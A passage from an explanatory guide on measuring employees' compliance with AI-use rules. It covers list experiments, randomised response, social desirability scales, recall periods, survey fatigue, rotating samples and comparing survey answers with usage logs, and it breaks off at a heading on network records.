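A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing it. The employer splits staff at random into two groups and gives both a short list of harmless statements. One group's list also contains the sensitive statement. Everybody reports only how many statements are true of them, and never which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their average counts should come from the extra statement:

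estimated share = mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it

Suppose a company asks 200 of its 400 employees how many of four statements are true of their last seven days: "I worked from home," "I ate lunch at my desk," "I travelled to another city for work," and "I had a meeting before nine." The other 200 get the same list plus "I pasted or uploaded a client document into an AI tool." The first group's answers average 1.80 and the second group's average 2.05. The difference of 0.25 suggests that about 25% of staff uploaded a client document. An answer of 2 doesn't reveal whether that person did.

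This holds only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they treat the others. The method also fails to hide answers at the ends of the scale, because a person who answers "5" has admitted to every statement and one who answers "0" has denied them all. Designers therefore include one statement true of nearly everyone and one true of hardly anyone. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) instead merged the lowest and highest answers on the longer list into a single option, "0 or 7". It estimated that 22% of the students surveyed had cheated with AI in a year.

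Newton's pilot also showed that people easily misread the task. As an attention check, he asked how many of six numbered statements were true. Only the fifth was, so the right answer was 1, but many participants typed 5. He then added a worked example and labelled the statements with letters instead.

Hiding each person's answer in a count adds random error, because counts vary a lot between people for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement. In the company of 400, if the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 95% margin around the 25% estimate is 1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 20 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 45%. Most employers have too few employees for a list experiment to give a useful estimate.

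Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment on 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Students shown four harmless statements said that an average of 1.821 applied to them. The average was 2.058 among students who also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, which implies that 23.7% had done so. When the researchers then asked the first group directly, 9.6% said yes. If the list estimate is right, only about 40% of the students who had cheated admitted it when asked directly.

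The range around that 40% is wide. The list estimate's margin of error was about 13 percentage points, against less than 3 for the direct question, and matching the direct question's precision would have taken about 24 times as many students. Estimates for subgroups are even less precise, and the published differences between them imply an impossible cheating rate of minus 10% among women in their first two years.

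Students were much more open about their future plans. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, close to the list estimate of 21.6%. Students can be expelled for cheating but hardly for intending to, which suggests that fear of punishment caused much of the concealment. The setting would have encouraged this fear, because the students' own schools sent out the survey through internal systems and reminded them of the penalties every semester.

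### Survey answers and donated chat histories

The list experiment can recover only what people know and are willing to count. The best test of how much that leaves out comes from people who do paid online surveys. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants, about whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there. Of the 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears on one of them, chosen at random. Using every respondent twice reduces the noise. The estimate was 14.2%, and its difference from the direct answer was not statistically significant.

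The researchers also had the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 other workers. They matched times to find the messages each worker sent to ChatGPT while completing a submission. A language model then judged whether ChatGPT's output had supplied or materially contributed to the worker's response. By this measure, 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

The groups behind the 68% and 11% figures differ too much to conclude that five out of six people lied. Everyone who donated a history used ChatGPT at least weekly, but only about 63% of the surveyed workers did. If the donors' rate applied to that 63%, and no one else had ever used AI on a study, the expected share among those surveyed would be 0.634 × 0.684, or 43%, which is still three to four times the reported share.

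The "ever" measure is also sensitive to classification errors, because a single positive among a donor's roughly 1,750 submissions puts that worker in the 68%. The model had to judge the submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT messages, about 31 per worker. When the lead author checked 100 of these by hand, the author and the model disagreed on 12. If half of those were false alarms, the model would wrongly flag about one in seven of the overlapping submissions in which ChatGPT had not helped. A worker with ten such overlaps and no real use would then have a nearly 80% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors fell at random.

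Nobody can calculate the true figure from this, but a rough allowance is possible. Halving the donors' rate to 34% lowers the expected share among those surveyed to 22%, still above the upper limits of both survey estimates (14.3% for the direct question and 18.7% for the list). Other differences between the groups could account for some of the remaining gap. The donors were experienced Prolific workers, and a person with 1,750 submissions has had many more chances to use AI than one with 200. On the other hand, the histories covered only ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month.

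Concealment does not explain all of the remaining gap. Assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, and the tenth of workers who used it most accounted for 78% of those. The other workers with any flagged use averaged six or seven such submissions over up to three years. Someone who looked up a fact for one survey in 2023 could honestly answer no because they had forgotten or didn't think of it as help, and the list experiment would not change that answer.

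Prolific workers also had little to fear, which may matter. In all 60 submissions where the study's instructions visibly banned AI and the researchers had made a payment decision, the worker was paid. Workers were also asked neutrally about "help", whereas Nguyen and Goto asked about cheating. Both facts would fit with the small gap between direct and list answers on Prolific and the large one in Vietnam, but two studies of such different people can't establish the cause. If a list experiment agrees with an employer's ordinary survey, staff may be candid, or the survey may miss AI use that they have forgotten or don't recognise as breaking the rule.

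Sehgal and colleagues compared one group's answers with another group's records, so the study does not give a sensitivity figure.

### Remedies that help and remedies that backfire

Bursztyn and colleagues advise choosing a remedy according to what respondents are trying to protect. The table applies their advice to AI use.

| Remedy | Example | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of anonymity | A web form that collects no names or staff numbers | Social image |
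| List experiment | Counting true statements | Social image, and fear of punishment |
| Randomised response | A private coin toss decides who answers truthfully | Fear of punishment |
| Asking about others | "Of the five people you work with most, how many…" | Self-image |
| Forgiving wording | "People differ in how much AI output they have time to check" | Self-image |

Randomised response gives everybody an innocent reason to say yes when asked whether they have broken a rule. Each employee tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they say yes whatever the truth. If 400 people take part, about 200 will toss heads, and every "no" must come from them. If 170 people say no, about 85% of that group have kept the rule and about 15% have broken it.

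Indirect survey methods have done poorly where researchers could check them. List experiments usually produce higher admission rates than direct questions, but this doesn't prove that they work, as researchers often assume, because respondents who miscount can also raise the rate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with the truth about each respondent, and in both the list was less accurate than asking directly. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of the firms that the list method identified as evaders were innocent, compared with 5% for the direct question.

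Randomised response has a similar record. Its estimates are sometimes close to the truth, sometimes far off and occasionally negative. In one set of experiments, at least 79% of participants said they had understood the instructions, yet fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* describes a study in which about 13% of respondents protected themselves by not answering as instructed. An innocent employee might likewise be unwilling to answer "yes, I leaked client data" on a company form because she tossed tails.

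A page of reassurance about confidentiality can also lead staff to expect a dangerous question, and some will become more guarded than if the employer had asked plainly. The evidence that promising anonymity helps is weaker than the popularity of such promises suggests, though people do seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when promised anonymity. Self-completed forms also work better than interviews.

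Forgiving wording is easy to add to a survey, but its results are mixed. A comparison covering four sensitive topics, including drink-driving, found no consistent advantage over a plain question. Another study found that a forgiving introduction increased admissions only among people who strongly wanted to look good. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping the introduction under about 25 words and leaving out moral adjectives such as "responsible". An AI survey that opens with "We know everyone is under pressure, and nobody will be blamed for irresponsible use" ignores the advice on adjectives and probably makes people more guarded.

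For most employers, a short, plain, self-completed form is the best starting point. A list experiment makes sense only when a company has thousands of employees and one important question to ask, and its employees fear punishment. The experiment should include a practice question, because a miscount can't be told apart from an admission.

### Scales that measure the wish to look good

Another approach is to leave the answers as they are and measure how inclined each person is to flatter themselves. The standard tool is the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which has 33 true-or-false statements about conduct that is admirable but rare, or bad but common. Someone who claims all of the admirable conduct and denies all of the bad is probably not being entirely truthful.

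*I never reuse passwords!* (Abels, Smith and Ortloff, 2025) presents a 13-item social desirability scale for security and privacy, with statements such as "I never ignore security warnings on my computer" and "I use different passwords for all my accounts". Scores correlated moderately with those on the general Marlowe-Crowne scale (Kendall's tau = 0.43), so the tendency to make oneself look good about security is related to the general tendency but not identical to it.

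Not everyone agrees on what looks good, so the researchers asked 867 Americans which of the behaviours were socially desirable. The share who agreed about each behaviour, which ranged from 68% to 84%, serves as its weight. A person's score is the sum of the weights for their flattering answers, divided by the maximum of 9.83. Someone who gave flattering answers only to the two statements above would score (0.79 + 0.78) / 9.83, or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

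The scale has no items about AI, although its developers tried to include some. Two candidate items, labelled "AI forbidden" and "check AI", passed the pilot, but the developers later dropped them because they correlated too weakly with the other items. They had already rejected an item about disclosing AI use because 10 of 30 pilot participants considered disclosure undesirable. The group was small, but the result is a warning for employers who assume that staff will want to be seen disclosing their AI use.

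Honest employees can also score high. Some people really do use a different password for every account, and at a company where the IT department handles updates, few staff get update reminders they could ignore. Older participants scored higher, by about 0.23 for a 45-year difference in age. Abels and colleagues read this as greater susceptibility to the bias, but older people may just watch fewer pirated films, which is one of the items on the scale. The scale also doesn't work for everyone. The researchers validated it only on people without a computing background, and excluded more than a third of their recruits for the validation study because they had one. The same restriction at a software company would exclude many of the heaviest AI users.

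An employer could still use the score as a warning. If the staff who score high are also the ones who report perfect AI habits, the compliance figure deserves less trust, but the employer can't use the score to work out how many points to subtract.

Little research has examined whether this bias affects reports of security compliance, and Sebastian Kurowski's two studies suggest different answers. Kurowski and Dietrich (2017), in *Response and Cultural Biases in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, classified the questions in 17 surveys and compared average reported compliance with national culture. Reported compliance was higher in more individualistic countries and lower in those with greater "power distance" (acceptance of unequal power). They concluded that the results contradicted the influence of social desirability bias. But averages from 17 surveys can't show whether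 individuals told the truth, and countries may differ in how well people follow rules as well as in how they report it.

Kurowski (2019), in *Response biases in policy compliance research*, gave 54 people standard compliance questions, a new set of scenario-based questions, and the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which measures the wish for approval. He found no significant link between that wish and reported compliance, but with 54 people a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. He did find a different bias in the standard questions, which counted people as compliant when they behaved securely for reasons unrelated to the policy. Such people may believe they are following a policy when they aren't.

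That second result matters more for AI than the null result. A careful employee who has never read the AI policy may remove client names from every prompt and sincerely report that she complies, while using a chatbot that the policy forbids.

### Anonymous, confidential or named answers

Before sending out a survey, an employer has to decide who will be able to link answers to individual employees. A confidential survey falls between an anonymous one and a named one: someone can make the link but has promised not to tell the employer.

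An anonymous survey protects staff only if their answers can't be traced to them. An older American study found that postcode, sex and date of birth together could identify 87% of the population. In most companies, department, job grade and years of service will identify people in the same way, and employees know it. A survey that needs results by team should use broad categories and publish nothing for groups of fewer than about ten.

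Confidential answers can still be linked to usage records. An outside researcher can hold the key that links them and return only totals, as Sehgal and colleagues did with coded identifiers for their donors. Fewer people will agree to this. Of the 767 workers they invited back, 425 supplied their Prolific records. The researchers were able to compare ChatGPT use in the two groups and found little difference, with a median of 0.25 conversations a day among those who agreed and 0.26 among those who declined. An employer who has usage data for everyone can ask the outside researcher to make the same comparison. Answers have to stay confidential even when the results are bad, because if a manager learns one name and acts on it, the next year's answers can't be trusted.

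Named answers suit attestations, but a company that also uses them to measure behaviour can test how much the names reduce candour. It randomly assigns staff to a named or an anonymous form with identical questions. Suppose 500 people answer each form, and 24% of the anonymous group and 15% of the named group admit to uploading a client document. The difference of 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5, estimates the share of staff who hide the act only because their name is on the form.

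The 24% is still likely to be too low, because some people will lie on an anonymous form or will have forgotten. To find the true rate, the company needs cases in which it knows both what employees reported and what they did. But the experiment costs almost nothing, and the board can learn from it that the 15% on the named form leaves out at least a third of those who did it.

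## Setting the recall period and how often to ask

The recall period is the stretch of time a survey question covers, such as the past week or the past year. The longer it is, the more employees forget or misdate. This causes recall error, a wrong answer from someone who is trying to be accurate. Shorter periods reduce this error, but one week can't represent a whole year, so an employer who asks about short periods has to ask more often. Frequent surveys lead to survey fatigue, in which fewer people reply and those who do take less care.

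Researchers have tested memory mostly by comparing people's reports of phone and social media use with logs, and lately they have done the same for AI use. The best experiments on survey fatigue paid students to answer questions about their mood several times a day. A quarterly compliance survey doesn't closely resemble either, so these studies are a better guide to the direction of an error than to its size.

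### How people answer "how often"

Suppose a form asks a paralegal how many times she uploaded a whole document to an AI tool in the past month. If she did it twice, once on the night before a hearing, she will probably count the occasions. If she did it about thirty times, she can't tell them apart, so she will estimate, perhaps by assuming "once or twice a day" and multiplying by 20 working days. If nothing much comes to mind, she will think of herself as somebody who seldom uploads things and guess "five".

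An employee who counts the occasions she remembers will miss those she has forgotten. If she multiplies a daily rate instead, a small error grows, since "once or twice a day" could mean 20 or 40 uploads over 20 working days. Guessing from habit is the worst method for tracking change, because she will write "five" after a careful month and after a careless one.

People also often remember memorable events as more recent than they were, so they may count an upload from nine days ago when asked about the last seven. Survey researchers call this forward telescoping. It distorts answers about short periods most, while forgetting has more effect on answers about long ones. In an invented example, staff forget half of their uploads within 30 days and half of the remainder in each 30 days after that, and they remember the rest as two days more recent than they were.

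| Recall period | Uploads they still remember | Uploads they report, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 92% | 116% |
| 30 days | 72% | 75% |
| 90 days | 42% | 42% |
| 365 days | 12% | 12% |

The annual question misses about seven uploads in eight. The weekly question overcounts because two extra days add a lot to a seven-day period. An employer can reduce the overcount by giving people a starting point they will recognise, such as "since you started work last Monday". Real forgetting won't follow such a regular curve. Someone who can't recall a year's uploads will usually estimate or guess instead, so annual answers can also be too high.

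### Reports compared with logs

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021), the largest check on this kind of answer, pooled studies that had both people's reports of their digital media use and logs of it. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, the correlation between the two was 0.38. People who reported more use did tend to use more, but their reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

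The averages were no better. The researchers could compare a group's mean report with its mean logged use in 49 cases, and only three of the reports came within 5% of the logged figure. Random individual mistakes should largely cancel out in an average, so the people in each study must have tended to err in the same direction. But that direction differed between studies, with 23 groups reporting too much use and 23 too little. The pooled estimate was 21% too high, with a range from 6% too low to 54% too high. A compliance team therefore can't apply a standard correction to its own survey.

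One reason for the poor accuracy, according to Parry and colleagues, is that people have trouble telling apart and recalling frequent acts that are part of daily life. Most of the comparisons were about phone use, which consists largely of brief glances in the middle of something else. Drafting a report with a chatbot takes longer and is probably easier to remember, but accepting a suggested sentence in an email program is much like glancing at a phone.

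Whether a question asks about duration or frequency may affect the direction of the error. In the pooled data, people tended to overstate how long they used media and understate how many times, although the difference just missed statistical significance. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 107 TikTok users who donated their viewing histories. About 60% chose a range for time spent that matched their records, and nearly all the others overstated it. When reporting how many times a day they used the app, 74% chose a matching range, and about two-thirds of the others understated it.

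Those match rates are generous because Yang and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 25%, so someone who ticked "4–8 hours" would match with anything from three to ten. TikTok's files also don't record how long anybody watched, so they inferred it from the gap between one video and the next and dropped most gaps longer than about three minutes. This could make logged time too short and accurate reports look exaggerated.

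If the pattern carries over to AI, staff will overstate the hours they spend with a chatbot and undercount their prompts and uploads. An employer could avoid both errors by asking staff on how many of the last five working days they used AI. Most people can count those days without estimating, though the answer doesn't show how much they used AI each day.

### What people remember about their AI use

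Few studies have compared people's accounts of their own AI use with their chat records. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) did this with 52 Americans who regularly took personal questions to ChatGPT or Claude. Before uploading their chat histories, participants said which kinds of help they had asked for, such as making a decision for them or laying out the options, and ranked them by frequency. An AI model then sorted their 140,834 messages into eight kinds of help. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named the kind they used most. Picking one of the eight at random would have given six or seven correct answers.

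Participants under-reported asking the AI what to think or do ("tell me" uses) more often than asking it for help in working something out ("help me" uses). When a "tell me" use was among a person's top three in the records, that person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, against 19% for "help me" uses. One participant wrote afterwards, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Self-image probably caused some of this difference, since forgetting alone would not favour the more flattering uses.

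The chat histories went back as far as December 2022, while the question covered only the past six months, which could have made people look less accurate than they were. Cheng and colleagues repeated the check using only the last six months of messages and got almost the same results. They didn't ask anyone about a shorter period, so the study doesn't show whether people would remember a week better.

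Some of the 40 people marked wrong may have been right, because the AI model also made mistakes. Its labels matched each of two human annotators' labels on just over 70% of test messages. It was least reliable at recognising requests to interpret a situation, and the annotators accepted fewer than half of those labels. After seeing the analysis, 92% of participants agreed that it reflected their use, but people may accept a convincing-looking chart even if they don't remember their use clearly enough to check it.

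People report AI use more accurately when asked only whether they used it for a particular task. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment that let some students use AI for a learning task. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points according to logs from the ChatGPT accounts provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports, which is close enough for many purposes. But the students reported using AI for drafting and editing less often than the logs showed. Staff are likely to be similar, remembering that they used ChatGPT on a tender but not that it rewrote two paragraphs.

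Employees who guess their AI use from habit will probably miss small uses most. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, had one group do a set of short tasks, with a chatbot if they liked, and asked another group only whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. Those who were only asked chose AI for 33% of tasks, but those who did the tasks used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. Almost nobody said they would use AI for sums such as 27 + 56, yet a fair number of those doing the tasks did.

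This study compared preferences with behaviour in two different groups, so it doesn't measure memory. It does show what happens when people base an answer on what they think they would do, as an employee who can't remember last month will when she fills in the form. The small uses she leaves out can matter as much as the large ones, because pasting in a two-line email to fix its grammar can disclose a client's name just as a long document can.

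### Converting a weekly figure into an annual one

The recall period also changes what a percentage means. Suppose 3% of staff say they uploaded a client document in the last week, and everyone answered truthfully. If the same people do it every week, the share over a year is also 3%. If each week's 3% is a new random sample of staff, the share over a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or 79%. A board that sees only the weekly figure can't tell whether a few people upload documents repeatedly or most staff do it occasionally.

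Rapid growth in AI use also distorts reports. Cheng's donors sent about twice as many messages each year as the year before. An employee whose use doubled steadily over the year and who answers an annual question based on her current habits will overstate the year's total by nearly 40%. With a quarterly question, the same growth leads her to overstate the quarter's total by about 9%.

### What repeated surveys do to the answers

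Asking employees every day would rely least on their memory, but there is evidence against it from experience sampling, in which an app prompts people to answer a short questionnaire several times a day. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, randomly assigned 313 students to either three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. They then gave 282 students three a day for two weeks, with either 33 or 82 items in each. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, varied both frequency and length in one study, also with students. The table gives their results as Hasselhorn and colleagues report them.

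| Comparison | How burdensome people found it | Share of questionnaires completed | Quality of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasselhorn: 3 or 9 a day | 2.0 and 2.6 on a 7-point scale | 71% and 68%, not a significant difference | No clear difference |
| Hasselhorn: 33 or 82 items | No clear difference | No clear difference | Mood ratings varied less in the long version |
| Eisele: 3, 6 or 9 a day | No clear difference | No clear difference | – |
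| Eisele: 30 or 60 items | Higher for 60 | Lower for 60 | – |

The students were tired of the questions, or at least annoyed by them, but mostly kept answering. Those given the longer questionnaire completed it as often as those given the shorter one, but their mood ratings varied less from one questionnaire to the next and were more weakly linked to how sociable they had been. A compliance team that judges its survey by the response rate would miss this kind of decline. Staff who tick "usually" every month because they ticked it last month could produce similarly steady answers, which the board could mistake for stable compliance.

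Payment may have kept the completion rates up. Students in Hasselhorn's first experiment earned €15 if they answered at least half of the questionnaires, and entered a draw for another €25 if they answered at least 80%. Eisele's students earned €80 for nine questionnaires a day and €40 for three. Hasselhorn and colleagues suggest that the promise of personal feedback may also have kept students answering. However, students who asked for feedback completed no more questionnaires than those who didn't, so an employer shouldn't rely on feedback to keep completion rates up.

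Employees may not react to frequent surveys the way students do. A meta-analysis of studies with working people, cited by Hasselhorn and colleagues, found that answers varied more when surveys were more frequent, whereas fatigue would make them vary less. But the studies also differed in many other ways. Sonnentag et al. (2026), in *Intensive longitudinal methods in work and organizational psychology*, still list careless responses and missing data among the issues that researchers in this field have to deal with.

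Careless answering means replying without paying attention to the question, for example by ticking the same box all the way down. Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, identified it from the time people spent on each screen. According to a summary by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Oslo, they found that more frequent questionnaires led to more careless answers and a faster rise from day to day, while longer questionnaires did not. A follow-up analysis of the students who answered three or nine times a day found no such effect, so it is still disputed whether asking more often makes answers more careless.

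Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, collect further signs of respondents taking less care over time. In a study of 706 American adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week, response times fell by 32%. Most of the drop came in the first nine prompts, which looks more like people getting used to the form than losing interest. The decline in care is clearer in another study, where the share of implausibly fast responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days. In a third, adolescents' reports of their time on social media agreed less and less with the logs.

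A rise in the share of careless respondents from 3% to 8% could push the reported rate of rule-breaking up or down. Suppose 5% of staff have broken a rule and would say so if they read the question. If careless respondents tick yes or no at random, the reported rate rises from 6.4% to 8.6%, and compliance appears to have worsened. If they always tick no, or use a chatbot that does, the rate falls from 4.9% to 4.6%. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 38.8% of Mechanical Turk workers said they had used AI to help them with a survey. Reversing the order of the answer options for a random half of staff would show whether many people are just ticking the first box.

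### When "no" is the quickest answer

Many questionnaires start with a filter question, such as "Did you use AI for work?", and ask more only if the answer is yes. In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared asking follow-up questions straight after each filter with asking all the filters first. When the follow-ups came straight away, respondents learned that "yes" led to more questions and began to say no. Asking all the filters first gave more accurate answers. The researchers also found that this kind of underreporting doesn't always happen.

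Earlier experiments had found the same drop in "yes" answers with questions about mental health. *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* points out that those experiments couldn't show whether people said "no" out of embarrassment or to finish sooner. A survey about AI use has the same problem, because an employee who says she didn't use AI avoids both the awkward questions and the extra two minutes.

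A company that repeats such a survey can record an improvement that never happened. Suppose 600 of its 1,000 staff use AI and 120 of those 600 upload client documents. In the first quarter they all answer truthfully, and the company reports that 12% of staff uploaded client documents. By the fourth quarter, a fifth of the users have learned to answer no when asked whether they use AI. If they are a random fifth, 480 people now report using AI and 96 report uploads, so the reported rate falls to 9.6%.

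Dividing by the number of admitted users fixes this when people drop out at random, because 96 out of 480 is still 20%. But a form that repeats its follow-ups for every tool is longest for the heaviest users, who may also have the most uploads to report. If 60 of the 120 people who drop out are uploaders, 60 uploaders remain among 480 admitted users, and the rate will seem to have fallen from 20% to 12.5%. One warning sign is a fall in reported AI use while the company is paying for more AI licences.

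Asking all the filter questions first helps less with a repeated survey, because staff remember the follow-ups from last time. It is better to ask everyone the same number of questions, whatever they answer. People who say they didn't use AI can be asked about something else, such as the training they would like. Online attestations need the same fix if "I have nothing to report" closes the window and "I have something to report" opens a two-page incident form, because employees can then save time by reporting nothing.

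### Whether being asked changes behaviour

A question can also work as a reminder. Someone who sees "Did you open the sources it cited?" every Friday may start opening them. Stone and colleagues call this reactivity and note that some health programmes rely on it by asking people to record their physical activity so that they do more. They also say very few studies have looked at whether the effect builds up over weeks of repeated questions, so an employer can't assume that it will or won't happen.

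If being surveyed leads staff to use AI more safely, clients benefit, but the survey result no longer describes the staff who weren't surveyed. People may also change what they report without changing what they do. Telling the two apart requires an objective record of the behaviour, which most studies of this kind don't have.

After seeing charts of how they used chatbots, 19 of Cheng's 52 donors said they meant to ask for fewer ready-made judgments. The researchers didn't check whether they did, and seeing your own records is a stronger prompt than a questionnaire.

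Repeating a survey can also make behaviour seem to change when it hasn't. In several studies, people reported more negative moods the first time than they did later, for no apparent reason, though some other evidence disagrees. If admissions about AI follow the same pattern, breaches will seem to fall between the first survey and the second, regardless of any training in between. It would be safer to treat the first round as practice and start the trend line at the second. Employees' understanding of a question can also change. An employee who learns partway through the year that a phone number counts as client data will begin reporting breaches that she used to make without noticing, and compliance will seem to get worse.

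### Four timings for one precaution

The table illustrates the choice for a single precaution, such as opening the sources that an AI-assisted document cites before sending it. It assumes 46 working weeks a year.

| Timing | Question | How people are likely to answer | Times asked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | "In the past year, how often did you open the sources?" | From habit | 1 |
| Quarterly | The same, for the past three months | From habit, with more weight on recent weeks | 4 |
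| Weekly | "How many AI-assisted documents did you send since last Monday? In how many did you open the sources?" | By counting, if there were only a few | 46 |
| Just after sending | "Did you open the sources cited in this document?" | From fresh memory | 46 for someone who sends one a week, 920 for someone who sends 20 |

An annual question mostly measures whether staff think of themselves as people who check AI output. A quarterly question has the same problem, so a rising trend could mean that staff are checking better or that they have a better opinion of themselves. Weekly questions suit people who send one or two AI-assisted documents a week, but someone who sends 20 will have to estimate.

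Asking right after each document avoids most of the memory problem but creates two others. A heavy user who sees the same box 920 times a year will tick it without reading it. She will also know the question is coming, which may lead her to open the sources or just to say she did. If answering "no" brings up a message telling her to check the document and send it again, she will quickly learn to say yes.

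Asking about a random one in 20 documents solves much of this. In the earlier example, 50 heavy users send most of the 1,150 AI-assisted documents each week, and the system would ask about 57 or 58 of those documents. About 50 of the requests would go to the heavy users, who would each get one a week on average, while each of the 150 light users would get two or three a year. If everyone answered truthfully, the result would be the true 13%, whereas asking people about their latest document gave 75%. The question has to appear after the document has been sent, because otherwise it would act as a reminder.

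Rare acts need a longer recall period. If 26 of 1,000 staff each enter a client's bank details into a chatbot once a quarter, only two of them will have done so in the week a one-week survey covers. If the survey covered the whole quarter and people remembered 42% of such events, as in the forgetting example, 11 would report it. The number would probably be higher, because people tend to remember an act that frightened them.

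### A rotating sample for 1,200 staff

For more common acts, a rotating sample lets an employer ask about one week at a time without asking everybody every week. Official labour force surveys in many countries use rotating samples. Suppose a company has 1,200 staff and can send out a two-minute form 48 weeks a year. It divides the staff at random into 12 groups of 100. Each group answers in two consecutive weeks and then has ten weeks off.

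| Week | Answering for the first week | Answering for the second week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group 1 | – |
| 2 | Group 2 | Group 1 |
| 3 | Group 3 | Group 2 |
| … | … | … |
| 12 | Group 12 | Group 11 |
| 13 | Group 1 | Group 12 |

Each employee gets about eight forms a year, which take 16 minutes in all. Asking everybody every week would take each employee 96 minutes a year and raise the company's total from about 320 hours of staff time to 1,920.

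If 70% reply, roughly the rate among Hasselhorn's paid students, the company gets 140 answers a week. If 20% of those report uploading a client document, the margin of error is 6.6 percentage points, which makes the weekly figure too rough to show to a board. Twelve weeks bring in 1,680 answers, but two answers from the same person provide less information than answers from two people. If each person answers twice and the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the total is equivalent to about 1,120 separate respondents. That reduces the margin to 2.3 points, and a change of more than about three points between quarters is unlikely to be due to chance.

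These margins don't account for the 30% who don't reply. If 40% of them had uploaded a client document, the true rate would be 26%, and rotation would not reveal it. The company can at least check whether the same people fail to reply every round and which departments they work in.

Asking in pairs of weeks shows whether the same people keep breaking the rule. If 20% admit an upload in the first week and most of them do so again in the second, the company has a group whose work probably requires uploading documents, and it should find them an approved tool. If only a fifth of them do so again, uploading is occasional and spread across the whole staff. Matching the two answers requires a code for each person, so the survey becomes confidential instead of anonymous.

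The pairs also show whether answering the survey once affects the next answer. Each week, two random groups answer the same questions, and the main difference between them is that one also answered the week before. Suppose that over a quarter the rate is 20% among people in their first week and 15% among people in their second. With about 840 answers in each group, a five-point gap is too large to put down to chance. Staff may have been more careful after the first form, or learned that "no" is quicker. They may also have remembered better, because the first form gave them a clear starting point and they included fewer old uploads in the second answer. Comparing the two groups' upload records would show whether behaviour changed. Until the company knows the cause, it should base its trend on first-week answers only, because those are comparable over time.

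A slow decline in candour over the year is harder to detect, because by the fourth round nearly everyone has answered six times. The company could wait until that round to survey one group, then compare its first answers with everybody else's. With about 70 replies from that group, only a gap of around ten points or more would be detectable.

This design doesn't work for a firm of 60, where each group would have five people and a weekly result could identify them. The firm can ask everyone once a quarter about the past week instead, choosing the week at random and not announcing it beforehand.

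## Checking answers against logs

To find out how many uploads its staff forget or hide, an employer has to compare their answers with a record of the uploads. Most companies already have records they could use. AI services log who used them, company networks log which websites people visit, and security software raises an alert when somebody sends out a file that looks confidential. Vendors designed these systems for billing, troubleshooting and stopping leaks, so each can confirm some precautions but not others.

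### What the approved AI service records

The simplest log holds no text. In January 2024, Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre with several thousand staff, gave its employees an internal chatbot called Argo. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) describes Argo's log, which recorded each user's name, the time, the model and settings, and the length of the question and the answer, but not the text of either. The researchers sorted the user names into science and operations staff and counted them. Fewer than 10% of employees used Argo in any month up to August.

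A log like this shows who used the approved tool, when and how heavily, but not whether a scientist typed in unpublished data. Many business AI services can also keep the prompts, but these show this only partly. If a consultant changes her client's name to "Company A" before pasting in a case, the prompt looks the same as one about an invented company. Her employer can count the times staff left a name in but not the times they took one out, so it can't work out what share of staff take the precaution. Logs contain even less evidence of whether staff check outputs. Software may record a click on a cited link, but not whether the person read the page, and it records no click if they look up the citation in a library database instead.

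The approved service's log also can't record breaches of the rule against unapproved tools, because those happen on other services. Of the 66 Argonne employees who answered a survey, 82% had used ChatGPT at some point, and Wagman and colleagues treat Argo's figures as a lower bound on AI use at the laboratory.

Logs at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, can miss AI use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the company's gateway, a checkpoint that every call from an AI coding agent passes through. Over about six weeks, 406 of 584 engineers appeared in these records. The other 178 may still have used AI, because the gateway doesn't meter chatbots, so a compliance report that listed them as non-users could be wrong by an unknown amount.

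Some companies can't get complete logs even for one approved tool. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,989 engineers at a company that gave them GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The researchers considered using Copilot's record of how often engineers accepted its suggestions, but couldn't reliably obtain it for everyone.

### Network, browser and device records

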